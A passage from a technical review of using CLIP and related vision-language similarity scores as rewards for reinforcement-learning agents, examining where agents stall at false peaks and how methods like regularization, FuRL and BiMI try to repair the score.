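The experiments also tested adding a reward model, learned from the same kind of comparisons, directly to the success reward instead of turning it into a potential. On the window and microwave tasks, this helped about as much as shaping, but on the button, burner and light switch tasks, it interfered with learning. This difference fits the theory, since errors in a directly added reward can change which policy is best.

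On the drawer and door tasks, the VLM did no better than a rule that ignores the images. It preferred the second image in more than 88% of comparisons. Because the program draws the pairs at random, this bias favors each image about equally often and pushes the learned scores together. The resulting potential is probably nearly flat, which would explain why shaping helped so little on these tasks.

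To isolate the effect of accuracy, Müller and Kudenko replaced the VLM in the door task with correct labels from the simulator and reversed a fixed share of them at random. They ran each setting 20 times. Learning became clearly more efficient once at least 60% of the labels were right. When most were wrong, agents at first tended to do worse than with the success reward alone, but they still learned the task, even when every label was wrong.

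The agents with only wrong labels eventually outperformed those with the success reward alone. Their potential pointed away from the goal, so at least part of the benefit must have come from something other than correct guidance. Müller and Kudenko suggest that any shaping may make exploration more efficient. The agents' settings also differed, with the VLM-guided agents storing their last 200,000 steps of experience and those with the success reward alone storing a million. The small gains on the drawer and the door are therefore weak evidence that the VLM's judgments helped.

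The experiments also don't test the waiting problem. Success in these tasks gives the agent a reward of 1 at every step and doesn't end the episode, so the agent has no reason to put it off.

### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

Besides false positives, a score can produce false negatives, which withhold reward from behavior that fulfills the instruction. Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm. They consider long tasks that come with a written walkthrough. The agent gets 1 for reaching the goal, and a CLIP-style model adds a reward for matching the current instruction. Their argument has five steps:

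1. The instructions are landmarks, meaning that every route to the goal has to pass through them.
2. The added reward acts as a heuristic *h*(*s*), an estimate of *V*\*(*s*), the best return still available from state *s*. With a single reward of 1 at the goal, *V*\* is γ raised to the number of steps remaining.
3. A false positive makes the heuristic too high. An agent that gets credit for a landmark it has missed must go back for it, so it is farther from the goal than the heuristic implies. If *h* suggests 10 remaining steps and the true number is 60, then *h* is 0.90 and *V*\* is 0.55 at γ = 0.99.
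4. A false negative makes the heuristic too low. This keeps it pessimistic, which means roughly that it never promises more than the agent can get. A single overestimate is enough to violate this condition.
5. Pessimistic heuristics have a limited cost, while the cost of overestimates can grow as the agent acts on them.

The last step relies on a 2021 analysis of heuristics by Cheng and colleagues. It splits the agent's loss, compared with the best policy, into regret and bias. Regret arises because the agent hasn't found the best policy for the altered reward, and bias arises because that reward differs from the original. The bias is at most

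$$(1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\sum_{t\ge 1}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\big[h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big]\right)$$

where β, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of the heuristic as it rises, and *Ṽ*\* is the best return under the altered reward. The first sum follows the best policy π\*, and underestimates increase it. The second follows the agent's own policy π, and overestimates increase it. If the heuristic is pessimistic, the second sum is never positive. If it isn't, the agent may move toward overrated states, meet more of them there, and increase the sum further.

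This feedback is plausible, and the false peak above is an example of it. But the formal conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because it compares upper limits on the loss, not the losses themselves. Huang and colleagues write that false positives increase the bias without an upper bound, but that can't be literally true in their setting. The total reward for the task is at most 1, so the total loss is at most 1. Regret is never negative, so the bias can't exceed 1 either.

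The second and third steps treat a match with an instruction as an estimate of the remaining distance, but the two have different scales, so a correct reward can still count as too high and a false one as too low. Suppose an agent correctly completes the first instruction and gets the full reward of 1, with 200 steps still to go. The best available return is 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, so the reward counts as a large overestimate. Conversely, a false positive of 0.25 in a state 100 steps from the goal counts as pessimistic because the true value is 0.37.

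The proof and the training method also use different discount factors. The analysis by Cheng and colleagues adds (1 − β)γ*h* to the reward and lowers the discount factor from γ to βγ. Huang and colleagues add the reward in training but keep γ. With β = 0.95, γ = 0.99 and a correct heuristic of 0.90, waiting forever would be worth about 0.75 under the lower discount factor, less than the 0.90 that the agent can get by moving on. With γ unchanged, waiting would be worth about 4.5. Without the lower discount factor, then, even an accurate heuristic can reward an agent for waiting. Huang and colleagues cap the reward for each instruction, which limits this effect but is not part of the proof.

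The landmark assumption can also fail. In one test in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent jumped straight to a rope, skipping the ladder and conveyor belt in the instructions. It got no credit for those steps, even though skipping them left it no farther from the goal.

With a raw similarity score, it may be unclear whether the model has overrated one state or underrated another, because a CLIP score is almost never zero and only the differences between scores affect what the agent does. In the false-peak example, the error could be described as the nearly finished pose scoring too high at 0.30 or the path scoring too low at 0.26. Either raising the path to 0.30 or lowering the peak to 0.26 would free the agent. A model that recognizes finished-looking scenes but gives low scores to the steps between them can therefore trap an agent without overrating any state in an absolute sense.

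## What have agents trained on these scores done?

Meta-World's door-opening task provides the clearest case of an agent reproducing part of a finished scene without doing the task. An expert policy moves the gripper to the handle, touches it and pulls. Fu and colleagues trained an agent with LIV's similarity scores, and it moved its gripper to where it should be after opening the door but never touched the handle, so the door stayed shut.

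In another task, the agent had to close a window, and the gripper moved close to it but again didn't touch the handle. Fu and colleagues treat this as a sign that the score carries some useful information, since it led the agent to the right object. But the gripper would also be near the window after closing it, so this behavior doesn't show whether the score favored the finished scene or any view with the gripper by the window.

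Fu and colleagues describe the training of these two agents inconsistently. According to the figure caption, the agents received both the task reward and the similarity, but according to the text, they received only the similarity. The discrepancy hardly matters for the door, since the agent never opened it during training and so could not have earned the task reward. It matters more for the window, because elsewhere in the paper agents that received both rewards closed it 60% of the time on average. If the caption is right, the figure shows one of the less successful runs.

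The door case fits a pull toward the end state, but it is weaker evidence for the caption explanation. Few web photographs of open doors include a robot arm, so the model can hardly have learned from captions where a gripper should be once the door is open. LIV may have learned something similar from its kitchen videos, which presumably show hands opening cupboards. The evidence is also a single path, plotted in two dimensions. Fu and colleagues say that the arm got stuck in the right corner, but it could have taken the same path if that corner scored well for some unrelated reason. One could test this by keeping the door closed and comparing the score in that corner with the scores at other places away from the handle.

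Fu and colleagues blame domain shift here too, but that alone doesn't explain why the agent went to the place where a successful attempt ends.

*Shaping Rewards with Temporal Information to Guide Reinforcement Learning* (Lundgren, 2025) describes an attempt at this door that failed in a different way. The agent touched the handle, then left and never returned. A preference for the final scene could cause this, but so could almost any other error in the score or the policy.

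### Ten tasks with and without the similarity

Fu and colleagues also compared success rates on ten Meta-World tasks, with five training runs per task and a million steps per run. In the combined versions, they multiplied the similarity by 0.05 and added it to the sparse task reward. All three versions below had a 0% success rate on four of the tasks (pressing a button, pushing an object, inserting a peg and moving an object to a target), which are included in the averages.

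| Task | Task reward alone | Task reward plus LIV | Task reward plus CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | 50% | 0% | 60% |
| Closing a drawer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Opening a drawer | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Reaching a point | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Closing a window | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Opening a window | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Average of ten tasks | 37% | 28% | 38% |

Adding CLIP's similarity made almost no difference on average. Results were better with it for the door and for reaching, and worse for opening the drawer. With five runs, a single run can change a task's success rate by 20 percentage points, so none of these differences is reliable.

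Agents trained on LIV's similarity scores never learned to open the door, while those trained on CLIP's opened it 60% of the time. If captions had created a strong preference for the finished scene, plain CLIP should have shown it at least as clearly as LIV, which had further training on videos. The best-known example of an agent skipping to the end state may therefore be better evidence about LIV than about CLIP.

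Agents trained on similarity alone, as in VLM-RM, had a success rate of 0% on all ten tasks, with and without goal-baseline regularization. They failed even to close the drawer, which agents with only the task reward managed every time. Fu and colleagues write that they used LIV in their experiments before the test of CLIP, so these results probably also come from LIV. The cause of the failures is also unclear, because a score that rises only at the goal, one that rises in the wrong place, or a random one could all lead to a 0% success rate.

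### RoboCLIP's results

RoboCLIP scores the whole episode with a video model, so its agents can get credit for movement as well as for the final scene. Sontakke and colleagues tested it on three Meta-World tasks: closing a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button. They first rewarded each agent for the similarity between its video and a sentence describing the task, then continued training with the true task reward. They measured their "zero-shot" results between these two phases.

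At that point, RoboCLIP's agents earned more than twice as much true reward as the comparison agents on all three tasks, and Sontakke and colleagues report that RoboCLIP's agents could already complete the tasks. The comparison methods, GAIL and AIRL, learn a reward by trying to distinguish the agent's behavior from a demonstration. They had the advantage of using the simulator's exact state, whereas RoboCLIP's reward used only images. But each got just one demonstration, and Sontakke and colleagues note that these methods usually need several. The comparison shows that a sentence can be more useful than one demonstration given to methods that need more data, but not that the similarity is an accurate measure of progress.

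The paper's summary claims "2-3 times higher zero-shot performance" than these methods for tasks specified by either text or video. In the experiments, "2-3x" refers to rewards computed from videos of a person or an animated hand, and the result for sentences is "more than double". The plots for sentences show returns, not success rates. A return can double without the number of finished tasks doubling, because Meta-World's dense reward also gives credit for partial progress.

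Sontakke and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps and then also used the true task reward to pick the best saved model for testing. They acknowledge that this would be difficult on a real robot, where no such reward is available. If an agent improved for a while and then learned to exploit errors in the similarity score, this selection could hide the later decline.

On harder tasks, such as turning on a faucet or pushing a coffee cup, the agents sometimes approached the object but didn't finish. Like the window case, this suggests that the score tracks the relevant object better than the change the task requires. It doesn't clearly show a preference for the end state, because the agents stopped at an early stage. After further training with one robot demonstration, these partly successful policies completed the tasks.

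Sontakke and colleagues also tried CLIP in place of the video model, scoring only the last picture of the episode against the sentence. This provided no useful signal. They suggest that CLIP lacks information about motion and task completion, but a single picture should be enough to show whether a drawer is closed, so CLIP should have helped here if it reliably recognized finished scenes. However, they describe the model as CLIP trained on ImageNet, while Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on data from the web, so it isn't clear which model they tested.

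### Later comparisons

Papers that use these methods as baselines have changed them, so their results are not direct replications. *MVR* (2026) replaces RoboCLIP's video model with a newer one, ViCLIP, and uses a different learning algorithm. It runs VLM-RM with ViT-H-14, chosen to match ViCLIP in size. A model of that size failed to teach Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid to kneel, so a poor result with it would be weak evidence against the original method.

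The task descriptions can differ as well. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a soccer task as "The soccer ball is in the goal" for CLIP but "robot pushing the soccer ball into the goal" for RoboCLIP. This suits the two models, since CLIP scores a picture and RoboCLIP scores a video, but a difference in results could come from the wording.

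*VLP* makes a broader comparison on its five Meta-World tasks. For most methods, it used the similarity scores to label which of two recorded attempts was better, then trained a policy on the recordings and labels. Policies trained this way succeeded 53.6% of the time with CLIP, 56.7% with VLM-RM's plain similarity and 42.2% with full goal-baseline regularization. RoboCLIP reached 53.4%, and the paper's own model, which had trained on other Meta-World tasks, reached 71.0%.

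CLIP and unregularized VLM-RM are the same kind of score, but their results differed, as their correlations did. Agents had a 62.9% success rate at pressing a button with CLIP and 72.8% with unregularized VLM-RM, so gaps of a few points between the methods are hard to interpret. Policies trained on preferences derived from R3M reached 60.4%, more than with any of the similarity methods above.

These success rates don't contradict the zeros on Fu and colleagues' ten tasks. A policy that learns from recordings can't explore freely, so it has fewer chances to find an odd position that scores well. The recordings may also contain many useful movements, so the policy may have less to learn from the score, even if the score is poor.

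### Scorers finetuned on expert play

Huang and colleagues trained agents on longer tasks in three games: *Montezuma's Revenge*; Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft; and Minigrid, a maze of simple colored shapes. As in their theoretical argument, a scorer rewarded the agent for matching the current instruction. The program moved to the next instruction once the agent collected a set amount of this reward.

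Huang and colleagues tested two such scorers. Pixl2R uses CLIP to score only the latest frame. ELLM- scores a short stretch of the episode, using either CLIP with an added memory or X-CLIP, a related model for video. Because the games look different from photographs, they first finetuned the models on expert play. They used about 80,000 pairs of instructions and observations for Minigrid and Crafter, and about 300 hand-annotated pairs for *Montezuma's Revenge*.

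Before training any agents, researchers altered matching pairs of recordings and instructions so that the behavior no longer fulfilled the instruction. They played recordings backward, added "do not" to instructions, swapped the order of two steps, and cut off a sequence before its second step. Each change should have lowered the score sharply, but the altered pairs still scored high. These errors suggest that the scorers respond to the objects and actions mentioned but are largely insensitive to how they are combined. A preference for finished scenes doesn't explain high scores for an unfinished sequence or a negated instruction.

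The trained agents' behavior supports the same conclusion. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents received reward across large parts of the room, even for falling off cliffs. They also tended to repeat easy movements, such as walking in the right direction, and to neglect harder actions that required good timing. In Minigrid, the scorer often failed to detect that the agent had reached the goal, which is the opposite of a preference for goal states. Huang and colleagues attribute those misses to Minigrid's abstract graphics.

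The scores in the next table combine the agents' success rates on the individual steps of a task. The curiosity bonus, from a method called DEIR, rewards the agent for observing something new. The last column shows the average percentage difference from the curiosity agent across the three games.

| Reward added to the task reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter | Compared with curiosity |
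|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
| Curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | – |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 | −49% |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |
| Pixl2R and curiosity | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 | −38% |
| ELLM- and curiosity | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 | −27% |

The 41% and 49% gaps partly reflect how useful curiosity is in these games. Comparing each scorer with an agent that gets no added reward is a better test of whether the scorer does harm. In that comparison, both scorers made little difference in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where Pixl2R lowered the result by 6% and ELLM- by 1%. Both did harm in the other two games. Pixl2R lowered the result by 50% in Minigrid and 44% in Crafter, and ELLM- lowered it by 22% and 36%.

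In Crafter, the instructions themselves may be partly responsible for the lower result. Huang and colleagues found that a fixed list of steps toward mining a diamond hindered the agent because it had no steps for dealing with zombie attacks. With those instructions, even a perfect scorer might have lowered the result. The way the program counts reward is another source of error, because many moderately high scores can move the program on to the next instruction whether or not the agent has completed the current one.

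Web captions alone can't explain the errors, because the scorers had also learned from recordings of the games. This finetuning had at least partly worked. On test recordings, 83% to 88% of the matches that the CLIP-based scorers accepted in *Montezuma's Revenge* were correct, as were about 98% in Crafter. The scorers became unreliable when agents behaved unlike experts. Expert play contains few falls from cliffs and few steps done in the wrong order, so the finetuning data may have included many examples of success but few of partial or failed attempts, much as the caption explanation supposes of web data.

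### False positives in a simulated reward

Huang and colleagues also built artificial scorers for three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* to separate the effect of errors from the flaws of a particular model. These scorers took the agent's position directly from the game, so captions, images and domain shift did not affect the scores. A correct version rewarded the agent for reaching each target in the right order. Another also gave a small reward for coming near a target. A third rewarded the agent for reaching each target regardless of order. Most agents also received a curiosity bonus from a method called RND.

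| Simulated instruction reward | Curiosity | Learning speed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | – | 0% |
| None | Yes | 0.550 | 100% |
| Correct | No | 0.287 | 100% |
| Correct | Yes | 0.608 | 100% |
| Also pays near the targets | Yes | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Ignores the order | Yes | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Learning speed here is roughly the share of training episodes in which the agent succeeded. Huang and colleagues treat an agent without an instruction reward as one whose scorer produces only false negatives. When trained with curiosity, that agent still succeeded every time, while both kinds of false positive seriously hurt performance.

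This supports the paper's claim that false positives are worse, but only for agents that can already find the goal by themselves. Without curiosity, removing the correct instruction reward lowered success from 100% to 0%, so false negatives can be just as harmful when the agent has no other guidance. The paper didn't test false positives without curiosity.

In another simulation, Huang and colleagues compared the two errors more directly. They removed a percentage of the correct rewards, or added rewards of 0.1 to the same percentage of irrelevant states. The false positives again did more harm. But equal percentages don't mean equal amounts of error. Suppose a task has 10 correct rewards of 1 and 1,000 irrelevant states. Removing 10% of the correct rewards lowers the total available reward by 1, while adding 0.1 to 10% of the irrelevant states raises it by 10, as much as all the original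 correct rewards combined.

The reward that ignored the order of the instructions produced behavior similar to the door case. The final instruction was to walk left to the door, and the agent kept trying to do that near its starting point without first getting the key that would have made this step useful. No image model was involved, so an agent can fixate on the end of a task simply because the reward doesn't depend on whether it has completed the earlier steps.

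### Training on CLIP similarity in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still train agents on CLIP similarity, partly because it is fast. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP took about 5 milliseconds and a generative VLM about 2 seconds. CLIP can score every step, whereas they estimate that a generative VLM could score only every 25 to 50 steps. They used CLIP in all their training experiments because of this speed and because it did slightly better in their small test of successful episodes.

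Results remain poor in scenes that look unlike photographs. *ARM-FM* (2025) tested CLIP similarity with goal-baseline regularization in MiniGrid, the same kind of maze that Huang and colleagues used. The goal sentences described finished states in detail, such as a "red triangle" (the agent) that had opened a door and reached the green square. The agents made no progress on any of the tasks. Since even descriptions of end states didn't help, this looks more like a general failure to interpret the scene than a preference for its final state. Domain shift seems the most likely cause, although the long sentences also require CLIP to match several objects and relations at once.

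*RMTL* (2026) describes a failure closer to the one the caption explanation predicts, and a workaround. A robot arm had to grasp an object, and the reward was the similarity between its camera images and a sentence describing the desired result. The reward was nearly flat for most of the attempt because the gripper spent many steps far from anything the sentence described. When three short sentences for approaching, aligning and grasping replaced the original one, the same model's score rose within each stage, and an agent could learn from it.

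This success suggests that the image encoder did register the intermediate states. At least part of the flatness came from comparing all of them with one sentence about the end. Besides better sentences, the agents needed a reverse curriculum, in which training starts close to the goal and gradually moves the start farther away. Without it, the score gave too little information at random starting positions for learning to begin. The score helped only near the states it described, which would be expected if it recognized those states but not the way to them. Domain shift or weak spatial detail could have the same effect.

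### Getting stuck without CLIP

Agents can also get stuck near a goal when their reward doesn't involve image captions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses a 2018 experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The agent received reward for being at the top of the ladder, presumably because success often followed, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

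Unlike a flat similarity score, this reward rose as the agent made progress, but it wrongly gave credit for an intermediate state as if that state were valuable in itself. The agent could collect this reward at every step, whereas completing the level would have ended the game. This is a real case of the false peak from the earlier examples, so an agent stopping just short of its goal is not, by itself, evidence of a bias toward typical end states.

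In *Private Eye*, another of the games, the agent had to catch a suspect at a window. It moved left and right below the window and sometimes jumped toward the suspect but missed. The learned reward apparently rewarded almost catching him. Someone who saw only this behavior might conclude that the reward favored scenes that look nearly finished, as in the door case. To test whether captions cause such behavior in a CLIP-trained agent, an experimenter would have to change the captions, retrain the model and see whether the agent still stops in the same place.

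## Can the score be repaired while keeping CLIP?

Retraining CLIP on captions that name intermediate states would be expensive, so several groups have kept the pretrained model and changed how they turn its output into a reward. Some of these repairs could make the score follow progress more closely, while others leave the score unchanged and reduce the harm it does. The extra information they need ranges from one more sentence to a complete hand-written reward.

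### A second sentence

The easiest repair is goal-baseline regularization, which needs only one more sentence, describing the neutral scene, such as "a drawer". Before measuring how far each frame is from the goal, it moves the frame's vector toward the line through the vectors of the neutral and goal sentences. The parameter α sets how far the vector moves.

The effect is easier to see in two dimensions. Put the baseline sentence at (0, 0) and the goal sentence at (1, 0). The horizontal axis then runs from "a drawer" to "an open drawer", and the vertical axis stands for everything else in the picture, such as an arm in front of the cabinet. (CLIP's vectors have many more dimensions and the full formula scales them to length 1, which this example ignores.) For a frame at the point (*h*, *v*), the reward becomes

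$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-h)^2 + (1-\alpha)^2 v^2\right]$$

A larger α therefore shrinks the vertical part and leaves the horizontal part alone. With invented positions for three frames, the rewards are:

| Frame | Position | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer shut | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.635 | 0.669 | 0.680 |
| Drawer half-open, arm in front | (0.5, 0.9) | 0.470 | 0.774 | 0.875 |
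| Drawer open | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.995 |

Without regularization, the half-open drawer scores lower than the shut one, because the arm moves its frame far from the line. At α = 0.5, the reward already rises from frame to frame.

This works only if the horizontal positions are in the right order, and the method doesn't guarantee that. Both sentences describe complete scenes, and CLIP wasn't trained to place pictures of half-open drawers between them. If the half-open frame were at *h* = 0.1, perhaps because the gripper hides the handle, its reward at α = 1 would be 0.595, still below the shut drawer's. Projection can also remove useful information, because full regularization deletes the vertical coordinate even if that is mainly where the drawer's position shows up. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore treated α as a setting to tune, and found that most intermediate values worked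 better than 0 or 1.

The toy car on the textured hill remains the best case for this repair, because its score became well shaped along the whole path. For the kneeling humanoid, regularization brought the score closer to human labels in EPIC distance, especially with smaller CLIP models, but EPIC distance doesn't measure progress.

Rocamonde and colleagues also tried regularization on the three poses that their humanoid had not fully learned. The agents did about as well with α = 0.2 as without regularization, and worse with 0.4 and 0.6. Perhaps the largest model has less to gain, or the gains were too small to affect the trained agents. The baseline may also have contributed, because it was "a humanoid robot" for every pose, while the goal sentences for these three all contain "standing up". Part of the direction from baseline to goal therefore probably describes standing, which the humanoid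 does from the first step. "A humanoid robot standing up" might have isolated the arms better.

In *VLP*'s comparison on Meta-World, full regularization lowered the success rate. Regularization can uncover information about progress that other features of the image obscure, but it can't add new information.

### The first picture of the episode

Zhang and colleagues' Reward-Zero uses the first frame of each episode, which takes no extra work to obtain. Its potential Φ is 0.7 times the similarity to the goal sentence minus 0.3 times the similarity to that frame.

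The penalty gives the agent a reason to leave its starting position even when the similarity to the sentence doesn't change. Suppose the gripper moves to the drawer handle, and the similarity to the sentence stays at 0.22 while the similarity to the first frame falls from 1 to 0.95. The potential rises by 0.015, as much as if the similarity to the sentence had risen by 0.021.

An arm waving in front of the camera would gain as much as one doing the task if it changed the picture equally. The penalty adds information about change, which is a good substitute for progress only when little else in the scene can change. That may be true when the task is opening a drawer, but in a cluttered kitchen an agent could raise its score by pushing things around.

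The full reward adds a bonus that should switch on near the goal:

$$R = r_{\text{base}} + \beta\,\sigma(\Phi_t)\,\big(1 + \max(0,\ \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})\big), \qquad \sigma(\Phi) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\Phi - \tau)}}$$

Here *r*_base is either the potential or its change since the previous step, and β sets the size of the bonus. Zhang and colleagues recommend τ = 0.7 and *k* = 10 as defaults, but a potential computed with CLIP would rarely come near 0.7. If a frame has a similarity of 0.30 to the sentence and 0.80 to the first frame, its potential is −0.03 and σ is about 0.0007. Unless they used a much lower threshold in training, the bonus was practically zero. If it did switch on, the agent would receive it at every step near the goal, which could reward it for waiting there. The guarantee of potential-based shaping doesn't cover such a bonus.

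Zhang and colleagues trained two agents to walk a four-legged robot to a target. Both received a hand-written dense reward, and one also received Reward-Zero. Over 2 million steps, the agent with Reward-Zero learned faster, reached a higher success rate and had smoother training curves.

The result shows that a small CLIP reward can help an agent that already gets good guidance, but not that the CLIP score could provide that guidance. Walking to the target was also a favorable case, since it was one of the two tasks in which the potential had risen reliably over the sample episodes. Peg insertion, where the potential was noisy, would be a harder test.

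### One sentence for each stage

A designer can also describe each intermediate state. In *RMTL*, this turned a nearly flat score into one that rose within each stage. The scorer then needs a way to select the description for the current stage, and *RMTL* first uses a fixed rule based on distances and later a learned manager. The distance rule already contains much of the missing information about progress, since it determines when the robot has finished approaching and should start to align. It probably also requires measurements that a camera-based reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

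Changing the sentence can create a new problem, because scores for different sentences aren't on the same scale. Suppose a gripper next to the object scores 0.30 for "approaching" but only 0.22 for "aligning". Completing the first stage then lowers the agent's reward by 0.08 per step, so it may earn more by stopping just before the switch. A designer can prevent this by adding a fixed amount for every completed stage, large enough to outweigh such drops.

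Other work on stages gives little evidence on whether they would help CLIP itself. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trains a reward model on demonstrations divided into subtasks, but for CLIP and LIV it uses one sentence for the whole task, such as "a robot arm grabbing the drawer handle and opening the drawer". This sentence names two stages, and no frame before the end matches all of it.

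*Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers a task's stages from expert videos, then rewards both moving to the next stage and progress within a stage. On 14 simulated manipulation tasks, these rewards improved learning speed and success rates over several baselines, and on some difficult tasks they matched or beat hand-written rewards. The information about progress comes from the videos, so the designer needs a person or system that can already do the task.

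### Ranking frames from successful attempts

FuRL, the method of Fu and colleagues, obtains examples of progress from the agent's own successes. It requires a reliable success signal and, in its full version, a picture of the goal. The pretrained model stays unchanged, but a small two-layer network follows each of its encoders, and the reward is the cosine similarity of the two networks' outputs. These networks learn from pairs of frames with a ranking loss:

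$$\ell = \max(0,\ r_{\text{worse}} - r_{\text{better}} + \delta)$$

If δ is 0.1 and the better frame scores 0.25 against 0.22 for the worse one, the loss is 0.07. It falls to zero once the better frame leads by 0.1. Three rules determine which frame counts as better:

- Before the first success, it is the frame whose image vector is closer to that of the goal picture.
- After the first success, a frame from a successful attempt counts as better than one from a failed attempt.
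- Within a successful attempt, a later frame counts as better than an earlier one.

The last rule adds information that captions may lack. It scores a half-open drawer higher than a shut one because the half-open drawer came later in a successful attempt. The second rule is cruder because it trains the networks to score the first frames of successful and failed attempts differently, even though those frames can be almost identical.

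In the button attempt where the original score tracked progress poorly, the adjusted score was generally higher near the goal. The added networks can use only the information in the encoders' vectors, so those vectors must have contained some information about progress that wasn't reflected in their similarity to the sentence.

Two of the three rules need a successful attempt, which an agent stuck at a false peak may never produce. FuRL therefore trains a second agent on the task reward alone, so it can move the arm away from the false peak. In each episode, the two agents take turns controlling the arm for a randomly chosen number of steps, and both learn from the shared experience. The turn-taking stops once the program has collected 2,500 samples from successful attempts.

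Fu and colleagues tested the parts on the same ten Meta-World tasks, with five runs per task. The first column below shows results for the second agent with LIV's original score, without the ranking networks.

| Task | Second agent only | FuRL without a goal picture | FuRL with a goal picture | FuRL with CLIP instead of LIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | 60% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Opening a door | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
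| Closing a drawer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Opening a drawer | 40% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Pushing an object | 0% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Reaching a point | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Closing a window | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Opening a window | 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Inserting a peg | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving an object to a target | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 54% | 70% | 76% | 70% |

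When combined with the task reward, LIV's original score averaged 28% and CLIP's averaged 38%. FuRL gained 48 percentage points with LIV. More than half of that gain, 26 points, came from the second agent, which limits the damage the score causes but doesn't change the score itself. The ranking networks and the goal picture added the other 22 points. The goal picture's contribution is uncertain, because the difference between 70% and 76% is only three of the 50 runs.

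These shares are approximate because the parts depend on each other. Without the second agent, FuRL failed completely on the button and door tasks, since the ranking networks had no successes to learn from. The comparison also lacks a version with two alternating agents and no similarity score, so some of the gain may come from more varied exploration.

In a further test without the pretrained model's vectors, the agent did worse than with full FuRL but better than with the task reward alone. This suggests that part of FuRL's benefit does not come from what the model learned from images and text.

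FuRL's advantage shrank when the goal position changed between attempts. It averaged 65% success, compared with 57% for the second agent with the original score and 50% for the task reward alone. Its success at pushing an object fell from 80% to 6%.

All the methods failed at inserting the peg and moving an object to a target. Fu and colleagues point out that both tasks require the agent to grasp an object before moving it, which makes an accidental success very unlikely. FuRL can learn the order of intermediate states from successful attempts, but it has few of them on the tasks where an agent most needs guidance. The goal picture is available from the start, but it wasn't enough for either task.

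### Paying once for each instruction

Huang and colleagues designed BiMI to reduce false positives. It collects the similarity scores of recordings that fulfill their instructions and sets a threshold that about 90% of them reach. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time its behavior passes the threshold for the current instruction and nothing for passing it again, so it can no longer accumulate reward from a long series of moderately high scores. BiMI needs a written walkthrough, and the team's scorers also needed finetuning on expert play.

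A threshold chosen this way limits how often the scorer misses correct behavior that resembles the recordings, but it doesn't guarantee a similar limit on how often the scorer rewards wrong behavior. An agent that falls off a cliff still gets the reward if the model scores the fall above the threshold.

BiMI's second part reduces the reward for instructions that pass the threshold too often. After each round of training, the program counts how often each instruction passed and calculates its share *p* of all the passes. The reward in the next round is

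$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{score} \ge q] - p,\ 0\big)$$

where *q* is the threshold and the bracketed term is 1 if the score reaches it and 0 otherwise. If three instructions passed in 30%, 15% and 5% of the steps, their shares would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and they would pay 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. A task with only one instruction would have a share of 1 and never pay anything, so this discount can't repair a reward that relies on a single goal sentence.

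The table shows the results for Pixl2R, which scores the latest frame with CLIP:

| Reward added to the task reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with the threshold only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and curiosity | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

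BiMI improved on unrepaired Pixl2R by 14% in *Montezuma's Revenge* and tripled its result in Minigrid. For ELLM-, the scorer that uses a stretch of the episode, the gains were 4% and 74%. In Crafter, the threshold alone slightly improved both scorers, but the full BiMI method lowered their results by 15% and 12%. An agent there has to drink water repeatedly to survive, and the discount treats these repetitions as signs of an unreliable instruction.

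BiMI looks less effective when compared with agents that had no CLIP reward. In Minigrid, adding Pixl2R with BiMI to curiosity raised the result only from 55.5 to 57.7. In Crafter, every version scored well below the agent with no added reward.

The clearest benefit was in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where BiMI and curiosity together far outperformed curiosity alone. The agents got much less reward for falling off cliffs and got the key in the first room more often. Huang and colleagues suggest that the occasional BiMI rewards gave the agent reference points, while curiosity helped it explore between them.

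The BiMI paper acknowledges that its method doesn't solve sparse rewards and may increase false negatives. The threshold discards any gradual rise in the score, so the agent's only information about progress is which instructions it has completed from an expert's ordered list.

### Practicing before the task begins

Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, keep the language score out of the final task altogether. Their method, LAMP, first lets a simulated robot arm practice among random objects, with a different instruction in each episode. The reward during practice is mostly for novelty:

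$$r = 0.9\,r_{\text{novelty}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{language}}$$

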